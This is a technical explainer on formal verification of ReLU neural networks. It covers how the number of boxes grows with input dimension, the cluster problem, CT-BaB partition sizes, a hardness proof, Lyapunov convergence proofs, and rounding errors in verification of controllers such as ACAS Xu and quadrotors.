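Suppose the gap on a box of width w is at most C·w^p for some constant C. The exponent p is 1 for intervals and, on smooth functions, 2 for linear bounds. Suppose also that the network has a margin of at least m everywhere in the region. The bound then proves the property on every box with C·w^p ≤ m, which means

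w ≤ (m/C)^(1/p).

If the region has side W in each of d dimensions, a uniform grid of such boxes contains about

(W / (m/C)^(1/p))^d

boxes. For the repaired radar network, separate intervals have a gap of w + 0.25w = 1.25w on a square box of width w. The margin is 0.625, so w can be 0.5. The range of v is 5 and the range of θ is 2, which makes 10 · 4 = 40 boxes.

The next table uses W = 1 and m/C = 0.01, so the grid has 100 boxes along each side for p = 1 and 10 for p = 2. The last row corresponds to a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset.

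| Inputs (d) | Boxes for p = 1 | Boxes for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 10^16 | 10^8 |
| 784 | 10^1568 | 10^784 |

Going from p = 1 to p = 2 reduces the number of pieces to its square root. With eight inputs, this can turn an impossible proof into an easy one, but with 784 inputs both numbers are too large to check.

The table also understates the number of pieces needed in high dimensions, because it keeps C fixed. In practice, each input usually adds to the gap, as θ adds 0.25w in the radar network, so C tends to grow with d.

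Refinement depth gives another view of the same count. A program that halves one dimension at a time needs log₂(W/w) halvings along each of the d dimensions, so a uniform grid has a depth of

D = d · log₂(W/w), with 2^D boxes.

Dividing each side into at least 100 boxes takes seven halvings per dimension, since 2⁷ = 128. The depth is then 14 for two inputs and 56 for eight. Depth grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but every extra level doubles the number of boxes. At a depth of 20, the program has about a million boxes. With two inputs, each box is 1,024 times narrower than the region in both dimensions. With five inputs, it is 16 times narrower in each dimension, and with 784 inputs, at least 764 of them still have their full range in each box.

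A smaller margin also increases the number of boxes more in high dimensions. If p = 1, halving the margin means every dimension must be split in half once more, which multiplies the number of boxes by 4 for two inputs and by 256 for eight.

### What adaptive splitting saves

A uniform grid uses the width that the most difficult point requires, even where the network is far from breaking the property. An adaptive program can use larger boxes there. If m(x) is the distance by which the output at x lies on the safe side, a box near x can be about (m(x)/C)^(1/p) wide, and the total number of boxes is roughly

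∫ (C/m(x))^(d/p) dx.

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) proves a closely related theorem for p = 1. It concerns programs that search for the maximum f* of a function f by evaluating it at chosen points. They are given a bound on how fast f can change, and they must certify that their answer is within ε of f*. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best such program needs a number of evaluations proportional to the integral of 1/(f* − f(x) + ε)^d. Here ε corresponds to the margin. A network verifier can also read the weights, so the lower bound does not strictly apply to it, but the formula shows what a better choice of boxes can achieve when the only information is a first-order bound.

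The saving depends on how quickly the output becomes safer as one moves away from the worst point. Working out the integral for three shapes gives the following growth as m shrinks, for a fixed number of inputs:

| Output around the worst point | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Improves in a straight line | log(1/m) | no growth |
| Improves with the square of the distance | (1/m)^(d/2) | log(1/m) |
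| Stays equally close to a violation everywhere | (1/m)^d | (1/m)^(d/2) |

The radar network belongs in the top row. Its worst point is the corner v = 5, θ = 0.5. Moving a distance s from that corner along either input improves the output by at least 1.3s, while a square box of width s has a gap of 1.25s. So a box can be as wide as its distance from the corner. The program can put one tiny box in the corner, surround it with boxes of the same size, then surround those with boxes twice as wide, and so on. Each doubling adds 2^d − 1 boxes.

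If this pattern holds in a region of side 1 whose smallest box has width 1/128, seven doublings cover the region. The region then needs 22 boxes for two inputs and 1,786 for eight, while a uniform grid would need 16,384 and about 7 · 10^16. Adaptive splitting avoids most of the extra boxes caused by a small margin, but not those caused by higher dimension. With 784 inputs, the same construction still needs about 10^237 boxes.

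In the bottom row, adaptive splitting saves nothing because the output is equally close to a violation throughout the region, so every box has to be as small as the smallest. Some of the saving is also lost when the worst output extends along a line or a surface. For p = 1 and a worst set with k dimensions, the number of boxes grows as (1/m)^k.

Training may push networks towards this computationally demanding case, because extra margin on a proved box does not reduce the violation loss, while the accuracy loss may still pull the output towards the limit.

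### The cluster problem

The middle row of the table shows a known difficulty in global optimisation. In *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, Du and Kearfott studied branch-and-bound programs that search for the minimum of a smooth function. These programs discard a box when the function's lower bound on that box exceeds the best value found so far. Near the minimum, the function is so flat that the programs cannot discard even very small boxes, which accumulate in a cluster.

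The size of the cluster follows from comparing two quantities. At a distance r from the minimum, the function has risen by at least about λr²/2, where λ is its smallest curvature there. The bound on a box of width w can be too low by K·w^p, where K plays the same role as C. The program can discard the box once λr²/2 exceeds K·w^p, so the cluster reaches out to a distance of

r/w = √(2K/λ) · w^((p−2)/2)

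measured in boxes. For p = 1, this number grows without limit as the boxes shrink. For p = 2, it stays constant.

Du and Kearfott tested this on the function (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², halving the final box width four times, from 0.1 to 0.00625. With a first-order bound, the number of remaining boxes rose from 119 to 236, 467, 927 and 1,057. With a second-order bound, it stayed between 11 and 14.

*The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) showed that second-order bounds (p = 2) can also differ greatly from one another. Its program stops when it has determined the minimum to within ε, so ε again corresponds to a margin. The number of boxes needed around the minimum does not depend on ε, but it depends strongly on K. One box is enough if K is at most λ/8, and at most 1 + 2d boxes are needed if K is at most λ/4, which is 17 in eight dimensions. Above 9λ/4, the paper's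 limit on the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. For K = 4λ and eight dimensions, the formula gives 327,680 boxes. A bound that is 32 times looser can therefore increase the number from one to hundreds of thousands, even though both bounds tighten at the same rate.

These counts assume that the minimum lies in the middle of a box. If it lies on a corner where boxes meet, 2^d of them touch it. This can easily happen with controllers when a program always cuts boxes in half, because the equilibrium is often at the exact centre of the region. Wechsung and colleagues mention methods that avoid this by first placing a box around the minimum.

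The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its worst point usually lies at a corner between pieces or on the edge of the region, and the output often improves linearly away from that point. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, cite a result by Wechsung that a first-order bound can be enough to avoid clusters when the minimum lies at such a corner, and prove that it can also be enough when a constraint, rather than flatness, determines where the minimum lies. A plain ReLU network is therefore less prone to clusters than a smooth function. A stability condition is more prone to them than the network alone, because it combines the network with smooth equations of motion and often with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

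### Partition sizes in CT-BaB

Shi and colleagues report how many boxes CT-BaB used for each of their machines. The last column counts the boxes that the verifier examined after training.

| Machine | Inputs | Boxes at start of training | Boxes at end | Share still unproved | Boxes in final verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, high torque limit | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | 0.0007% | 12 |
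| Pendulum, low torque limit | 2 | 58,080 | 2,286,676 | 0.09% | 14,196 |
| Path tracking, high torque limit | 2 | 40,400 | 596,100 | 1.6% | 60,079 |
| Path tracking, low torque limit | 2 | 40,400 | 1,325,095 | 0.4% | 78,144 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 19,200 | 3,411,802 | 0.3% | 134,187 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 12,480 | 3,795,905 | 0.05% | 17,940 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 46,336 | 18,977,973 | 4.4% | 40,603,447 |
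| Quadrotor | 6 | 46,336 | 29,015,573 | 4.4% | 154,390,951 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 44,032 | 20,448,758 | 6.0% | 2,745,392,253 |

The first two pendulums have the same two inputs, region and network size. They differ only in motor strength, yet one ended with 33 times as many boxes as the other. The ratio is 210 when counting only the boxes that training added to the initial grid.

The most likely reason is the difference in how far each motor's torque exceeds gravity's. The stronger motor can produce about eight times the greatest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, while the weaker one exceeds it by only 2%. In some states the weaker motor can barely make progress, so the Lyapunov function falls slowly and the proof needs small boxes. The longer training time, 11 minutes instead of 1.7, may also explain part of the difference. CT-BaB never merges boxes, so a longer run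 can accumulate splits that the final network no longer needs.

The number of boxes grows much more slowly with dimension than it would with a fixed number per side. The low-torque pendulum's partition has as many boxes as a square grid with 1,512 per side. A grid that fine in eight dimensions would have about 3 · 10^25 boxes, whereas the largest quadrotor's partition has 2.7 billion, equivalent to only 15 per side. High-dimensional proofs succeed only if a coarse division is enough almost everywhere.

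At the end of training, the eight-dimensional quadrotor had fewer boxes than the six-dimensional one, but its remaining boxes were much harder to prove. For each unproved box, the verifier examined about 2,200 boxes on average, compared with about 120 in six dimensions. If the splits were evenly distributed, this would mean about ten further levels of refinement instead of six.

For networks with eight neurons per hidden layer, the verifier processed the 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, or nearly a million per second. At that speed, the 10^10 boxes in the first table (five inputs, p = 1) would take about three hours, and the 10^16 boxes for eight inputs more than 300 years.

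Including training, CT-BaB took 2.8 hours on the largest quadrotor, while the counterexample-guided method took 9.0 hours. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, CT-BaB was slightly slower overall (1.51 hours against 1.24) but verified a much larger region. With the high torque limits, CT-BaB was faster overall on the two-input pendulum (1.7 minutes against 8.9) and on path tracking (3.4 minutes against 13.1), but slower on the output-feedback pendulum (11.9 minutes against 8.8).

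### A limit for worst-case networks

Better bounds and splitting rules cannot remove the exponential growth for every network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network with d inputs and one output ever produces a positive number. A verifier has to decide this to check the property "the output is never above zero".

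The network is linear on each piece of the input space, so listing all the pieces and solving a linear program on each always works, though it is slow. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, the switching lines divide the input space into at most about n^d pieces. With h hidden layers of n ReLUs each, there are at most about n^(h·d) pieces.

Froese and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, any method for checking positivity has a worst-case running time in which the exponent of the network's size grows in proportion to d, even with one hidden layer. Listing all the pieces is therefore close to the best possible method. The hypothesis is the widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables, requires exponential time in the worst case. The result rules out a method whose running time is exponential in d but grows only as,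 say, n³ in the size of the network, which could handle very large networks with few inputs. Such a method does exist for the related question of whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

The proof turns a problem about graphs into a network. Suppose every node of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find one node of each colour such that all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. Under the same hypothesis, this takes time of order n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The network has k inputs, and each input selects a node of one colour:

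1. Every node gets a whole number as its code. The codes come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum.
2. For each node, three ReLUs build a narrow spike of height 1 in the input for its colour, centred on the node's code. The spike is the same kind that can hide between test points.
3. For each connection between two nodes, three more ReLUs build a spike in the sum of the two inputs, centred on the sum of the two codes. Since all the sums are different, each spike belongs to exactly one connection.
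4. The output adds up all the spikes and subtracts a constant.

With three colours, the spikes add up to 6 if the inputs select three nodes that are all connected to each other, because three node spikes and three connection spikes all reach their peak. If no such group exists, the sum never exceeds 5. The network then subtracts 5, so its output is positive for some input exactly when the graph contains such a group. A fast verifier would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly.

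All the positive outputs lie within the range of the codes, so restricting the inputs to a box does not make the question easier. Froese and colleagues show that estimating a network's maximum within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. Having few inputs can make the problem easier, but it becomes hard again as the number of layers grows, even with a single input.

But these results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and trained networks can be far easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the limit on the number of pieces is 50^30, or about 10^51. Verifiers still settle each of the standard queries in under two minutes. The network in the proof contains a separate spike for every node and connection, spread over a long range of codes, and a verifier has to rule out a huge number of combinations. There is no reason to expect such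 a pattern in a network that steers an aircraft.

Certified training has even more freedom because it can produce a network with a short safety proof, rather than having to decide whether an arbitrary network is safe. A network with a constant output is easy to verify however many inputs it has. Froese and colleagues show that some questions also become easier for restricted types of network. For input-convex networks, whose outputs curve only upwards, one common measure of how fast the output can change can be computed in polynomial time.

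The theorem therefore does not rule out proofs for networks that training has made easy to verify, but it does not guarantee that training can find such a network with good accuracy. If the task requires the network's output to change sharply in response to many combinations of inputs, the network may lose accuracy or its violation loss may never reach zero.

### Ways to handle more inputs

The most direct remedy is to split only the inputs that contribute most to the gap. Suppose a network has eight inputs and the gap is the sum of their contributions. Over their full ranges, three inputs contribute 10 times the margin each, and the other five contribute a tenth of the margin each. The program can leave those five unsplit, which uses up half the margin. The first three share the other half, so each must be split into 60 parts, making 216,000 boxes. If all eight inputs contributed 10 times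 the margin, each would have to be split into 80 parts, making 1.7 · 10^15 boxes.

Experiments support this remedy for small numbers of inputs. On ACAS Xu, the BaBSB method of Bunel and colleagues, which estimates the benefit of each possible split, settled 98.4% of the properties with a limit of one hour per property. Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours, and BaBSB reached that share about a hundred times faster. BaBSB differs from Bunel and colleagues' longest-edge method only in how it chooses the dimension to split. They attribute a significant part of the improvement over Reluplex to this choice and the rest to tighter bounds. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, CT-BaB succeeded only with a good choice of dimension. But this remedy works only when some inputs hardly affect the gap. In an image, many pixels usually have a small effect, and these effects add up.

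With splitting on neurons, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs instead of the number of inputs. This helps when only a few ReLUs are unstable, as in a small neighbourhood of an image. One of the digit networks that Bunel and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLUs. On a region large enough to make all of them unstable, there could be up to 2^1226 cases, or about 10^369. That is fewer than the 10^784 boxes in the first table, but still far too many to check. Splitting on neurons helps little when there are few inputs. On ACAS Xu, it gave similar results to splitting the longest edge.

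CLIPPER, the verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, splits neurons, inputs and intermediate states of a controlled machine. In a standard set of benchmarks, it proved six of the eight true specifications, but only for systems with six or fewer state variables. For an airplane with 12 state variables, it computed the reachable states in 14.6 seconds, although the specification was false. For a quadrotor, also with 12, it reached no conclusion. Dimension isn't the only obstacle, since CLIPPER also failed on a spacecraft with only four state variables.

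Splitting intermediate states also helps less than the reduction in volume suggests, because it made the final sets only about 8% narrower in each dimension.

A third possibility is that the inputs have fewer independent dimensions than they seem to. Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If a formula describes that surface, the program can split the few variables in the formula instead of the raw inputs. For the output-feedback quadrotor, a formula computes the lidar distances from the quadrotor's position and tilt, so the proof has eight dimensions however many rays the sensor uses. But such a proof covers only inputs that follow the formula exactly. Real sensor noise would need its own variables, and no exact formula is available for photographs.

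Engineers can also prove the property on a smaller region. Halving every side of the region divides the number of boxes in a uniform grid by 2^d for d inputs, or by 256 for eight. Shi and colleagues followed earlier work in using a much smaller region for the eight-dimensional quadrotor than for the six-dimensional one. In the smaller region, position may vary by 0.1 in each direction instead of 0.75, and speed by 0.2 instead of 4. Even there, the proved region of attraction takes up only about 0.1% of the volume.

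The designers of ACAS Xu reduced the input dimension by training separate networks for fixed values of two variables, the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Fixing the previous advisory loses nothing because it has only five possible values. But the time is continuous, and proofs for nine fixed values do not by themselves show how the system should behave between them.

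## Which global properties fit the method

Bounding and splitting work best for a property that concerns one input at a time, applies to a box, and can hold with a positive margin. The ACAS Xu properties have this form. So do two properties of a controller that lands a simulated rocket on a barge, which Yang and colleagues used to test their method of repairing networks with exact output sets. The controller has nine inputs, including the rocket's tilt and rotation. Each property covers one direction of tilt. If the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees in that direction and is tipping further, the network must counteract the tilt with the main engine or the side thrusters. Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each, and all 15 runs ended with a proof after at most six rounds and 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 runs and fell by at most 16.5% in the others.

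Other kinds of property cause more difficulty:

| What the property requires | Tested example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on the output at each input | A leaning rocket steers against its tilt | Only the size of the region |
| Convergence to an equilibrium | A pendulum swings upright and stays there | Zero margin at the equilibrium |
| A relation between two inputs | A score never falls when one input rises | Twice as many inputs, and often zero margin |
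| Safety over many time steps | A drone avoids obstacles | Bounds loosen at every step |

### Convergence and zero margin

The decrease condition has no margin at a controller's equilibrium, because the Lyapunov function V is zero both before and after the step. Even a slightly loose bound therefore makes the proof fail there.

Yang and colleagues, who train controllers on counterexamples, changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour cuts through the equilibrium. How much this helps depends on V. Suppose a point on a line moves by x_next = 0.9x, and V must fall by at least 5% per step. With V = |x|, the program must prove that 0.9|x| − 0.95|x| is never positive. On a box from −w to w, the best line above the first term is the constant 0.9w, so the proof fails. A cut at zero makes both terms linear on each half, and the proof succeeds. With V = x², both terms are still curved after the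 cut. If the program bounds them separately, the sum of the two lines is positive somewhere on every box that starts at zero, however narrow, so the proof still fails.

Rounding adds to the problem. At x = 0.0001, V = x² is 10^-8, so a required decrease of 0.1% is only 10^-11. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near 1 are thousands of times larger.

Yang and colleagues' published code therefore excludes a small hole around the equilibrium from verification. By default, the hole is 0.1% as wide as the region. For a pendulum whose two state variables range from −12 to 12, it extends about 0.012 in each direction from the equilibrium, and four boxes cover the rest of the region. Shi and colleagues adopted the same formulation and verifier for CT-BaB. They state the decrease condition for the whole region and don't describe a hole, but their proofs may depend on one too.

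A proof with a hole does not establish convergence to the equilibrium itself. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) works out what such a proof does establish when the hole has radius ε and, everywhere else, V is positive and falls by more than ζ per step.

1. A machine that starts with V = V₀ can take at most about V₀/ζ steps before it enters the hole. With V₀ = 1 and ζ = 0.001, that is about 1,000 steps.
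2. Inside the hole, V may rise, and the next step may lead out again. But the equations of motion, the controller and V all change at limited rates, so after this step V is at most c·ε for some constant c.
3. Outside the hole, V falls again until the machine returns. So after the first entry, V never exceeds c·ε.

The machine thus ends up in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stays there. Engineers can shrink this neighbourhood by proving the condition with a smaller hole, which takes more boxes.

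*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a set of the form V ≤ c₁ instead of a box. Its systems evolve in continuous time, so a trajectory cannot jump over the edge of this set. If V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory can leave the region through its boundary, then every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ enters the set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. When the verifier finds a counterexample near either edge, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude that point. The boxes it has already verified remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states.

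Proving the decrease on even a thin band of V values is useful. For a quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues proved it only for V between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This shows that a quadrotor that starts in the set V ≤ 0.2 stays there, but not that it approaches the hovering state. They also report a region of attraction 150,000 times larger than in earlier work, but they tested it with attacks that found no counterexample and did not prove it.

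For some machines, a separate argument can prove convergence inside the hole. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) considers machines whose motion under the controller is linear on each of finitely many pieces. If the equilibrium lies inside one piece, the next state there is A·x for a fixed matrix A, and the machine converges if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. The hole only has to be small enough that trajectories starting in it stay within this piece. The argument fails if a ReLU switches exactly at the equilibrium.

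Exact equalities belong in the network's architecture, since training on a bound can't be expected to produce them. For instance, the controller has to output exactly the thrust u\* that keeps the machine at x\*. Yang and colleagues guarantee this by computing

u(x) = N(x) − N(x\*) + u\*,

where N is an ordinary network, and then limiting the result to the allowed range. Li and colleagues point out that two earlier methods did not ensure this equality. The target state was then not an equilibrium at all, and the claimed convergence was unsound.

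### Pairs of inputs

Some properties compare two inputs. Monotonicity requires that raising a certain input feature never lowers the output. Individual fairness requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. Global robustness requires the same label for any two inputs within a distance ε of each other.

A program can check such a property by running two copies of the network side by side, which turns the property into an ordinary one for a network with twice as many inputs. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network become ten, so a grid with 10 boxes per side grows from 100,000 boxes to 10 billion.

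Comparing two copies also brings back the zero margin, because the two inputs in a pair can be the same. For monotonicity, bounding the derivative avoids both problems. In the radar network, the derivative of y₂ − y₁ with respect to θ is −0.25 where v < θ and −2.25 where v > θ. The upper bound of −0.25 proves that y₂ − y₁ falls as θ rises, without splitting the box.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) trains an ordinary network with a penalty for violating monotonicity, verifies monotonicity with an exact solver, and strengthens the penalty until the verification succeeds.

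A fairness property does not always double the number of inputs, because two people who differ only in one yes-or-no attribute share all the other inputs. But when a decision depends on whether a continuous score exceeds a threshold, the scores for both values of the attribute have to cross the threshold at exactly the same points in the shared inputs. A network that ignores the attribute does this automatically. For other networks, the property usually has to allow a small difference in score or exempt people near the threshold. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) train a network with a loss that penalises different outcomes for similar people, then compute provable bounds on its fairness.

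Strict global robustness is impossible. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a continuous score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. On a straight line between inputs of different classes, the score must cross zero, and inputs on either side of the crossing get different labels, however close together they are. For example, the radar network reports an object at v = 1, θ = 1 and ignores one at v = 4, θ = 1. It switches at v = 1.5, so speeds of 1.499 and 1.501 lead to opposite decisions. Training can move the switch but can't remove it unless the network gives every input the same label. Rounding the inputs does not help, because the label then changes at the edge between two cells.

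Training therefore needs a weaker property. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the network answer "uncertain". Two nearby inputs must not get different classes, but one can get a class and the other "uncertain". The network names a class only if its score leads every other score by more than K·ε, where K limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. The lead cannot disappear within a distance of ε, so no input there can get a different class.

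For the radar network, y₂ − y₁ changes by at most about 2.7 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.1, the lead has to exceed 0.27, so at θ = 1 the network would output "uncertain" for speeds between about 1.32 and 1.68. This proof doesn't require pairs or a partition. But a single K has to cover the entire input space, and a loose K makes the network output "uncertain" more often than necessary.

### Whole trajectories

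Engineers can prove safety over many time steps either by showing that no single step leaves a safe set, as is done for stability, or by carrying output bounds forward through a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a point moves by x_next = x + 0.1u with u = −x, and has to stay between −1 and 1. Plain interval bounds ignore the link between x and u, so each step makes a box 1.1 times as wide, although the real set shrinks to 0.9 times its width. Two boxes are enough to prove safety for one step. If x starts between 0 and 1, the next state is bounded between −0.1 and 1, which is safe, and the other half is symmetrical. Over 50 steps, however, a box grows to 117 times its original width, so proving safety for those 50 steps alone takes about 118 starting boxes. Linear bounds would be exact in this example, but their errors also build up when the motion is nonlinear.

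One-step proofs are difficult because they require finding a set of states that the machine never leaves. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, say that this has proved extremely hard for all but the simplest dynamics. They instead train controllers that are provably safe for the first K steps, such as a controller for a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. The loss combines the reward, violations in simulated runs and a bound on the states the machine can reach.

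The program starts with a small K and raises it gradually. Safety must also hold at every earlier step, so the program stores starting states that led to a violation or a near miss and continues to train on them. If a controller is provably safe only from some starting states, the program keeps it for those and trains another for the rest. This partitions the starting states into pieces that can have different networks.

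Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested this on lane following, a car avoiding obstacles, and three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. They proved safety for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. In simulation, the controllers remained safe for far more steps than the proof covers. The proof applies to a neural network that models the machine's motion, not to the machine itself.

For ACAS Xu, the difference between single outputs and whole trajectories matters in practice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They worked backwards from collisions using rounded states, and refined the rounding wherever the proof failed. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original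 networks allow a collision.

None of the ten standard properties rules this out, because each restricts the scores at a single moment. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Networks that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy it at every step, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight on. Proving all ten properties would therefore not show that the aircraft avoid collisions. Bak and Tran tested the original networks, most of which violate at least one of the properties, so their result may not carry over to the repaired versions.

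### Properties that contradict each other or the labels

The violation loss can reach zero only if some network satisfies all the properties. Suppose the car must report every object that is stationary or approaching, with y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 for v from 0 to 5, and ignore every object that is stationary or receding, with y₂ ≥ y₁ + 0.1 for v from −5 to 0. A network can satisfy either property but not both, because they conflict at v = 0. The two violation distances at v = 0 add up to at least 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, whatever the weights. ART would keep splitting the boxes next to v = 0 until it reached its epoch limit.

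Engineers can find such contradictions before training. Where the boxes of several properties overlap, a linear program can determine whether any output satisfies all their conditions. Conditions joined by "or" require a separate check for each combination of alternatives.

Removing the overlap may not be enough. If the second region ended at v = −0.001, the difference between the scores would have to change by 0.2 over a distance of 0.001. A slope that steep requires large weights, which loosen the bounds. The two rocket properties are easier to satisfy together because 12 degrees of tilt separate their regions, so the network can change its response more gradually.

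Training labels can contradict a property too. ART's labels for ACAS Xu came from the original, unsafe networks. Property 7 forbids strong turns everywhere, so training on any example labeled with a strong turn pushes the weights away from satisfying it. The only remedy is to remove or relabel those examples.

### Inputs that no box describes

For images, a box of pixel values rarely matches the set that an engineer has in mind. For example, suppose a black image contains a thin white digit 1, and a second image contains the same digit shifted far enough sideways that the two strokes do not overlap. The smallest box that contains both images lets every pixel of either stroke vary independently between black and white. If each stroke has 20 pixels, the box has 2^40 corners, or about a trillion images, including one that shows both strokes and one that is completely black.

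A property that requires the label "1" throughout this box would require it for the black image. The corresponding box for the digit 7 also contains the black image, so the two properties contradict each other. Local robustness mostly avoids this problem by staying close to a given image, but then the proof does not cover the shifted digit.

Networks inside computer systems are much easier to specify. Their inputs are often numbers with known ranges, such as queue lengths or response times, and engineers can write many requirements as inequalities. For example, a network that sets a computer's sending rate must not raise it while packet loss is above a certain level. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023) describes a system that alternates between training and verification. It produced verified networks for all five applications in the study and was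 on average 2.8 times faster than a plain loop of training and verification.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. A computer rounds each intermediate result, so the network that runs is a slightly different function, and its output can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10^8) − 10^8 gives 0, whereas 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) gives 1. Errors this large require huge weights that cancel each other out, but if the property holds by a margin near zero, even a tiny error can break it.

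The verifier rounds its own calculations too. If rounding moves an upper bound from just above the limit to just below it, the verifier wrongly reports that the property is proved. Always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down prevents this. For the proof to cover the running network, the verifier must also allow for the largest rounding error in each of the network's operations, or the engineer must require a margin larger than the total error.

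The disagreement over whether 35 or 36 ACAS Xu networks are unsafe may come from such rounding, as Yang and colleagues state in their repair study, or from counting N2,9 twice because it violates two properties. But Lin and colleagues class exactly 9 of the 45 networks as safe, so if 35 is the right count, they classed one safe network as unsafe. Running that network on the supposed counterexample with higher precision would show whether the violation is real. This mistake would do little harm, since ART would only have retrained a network that was already safe, but a rounding error in the other direction would result in certifying an unsafe network.
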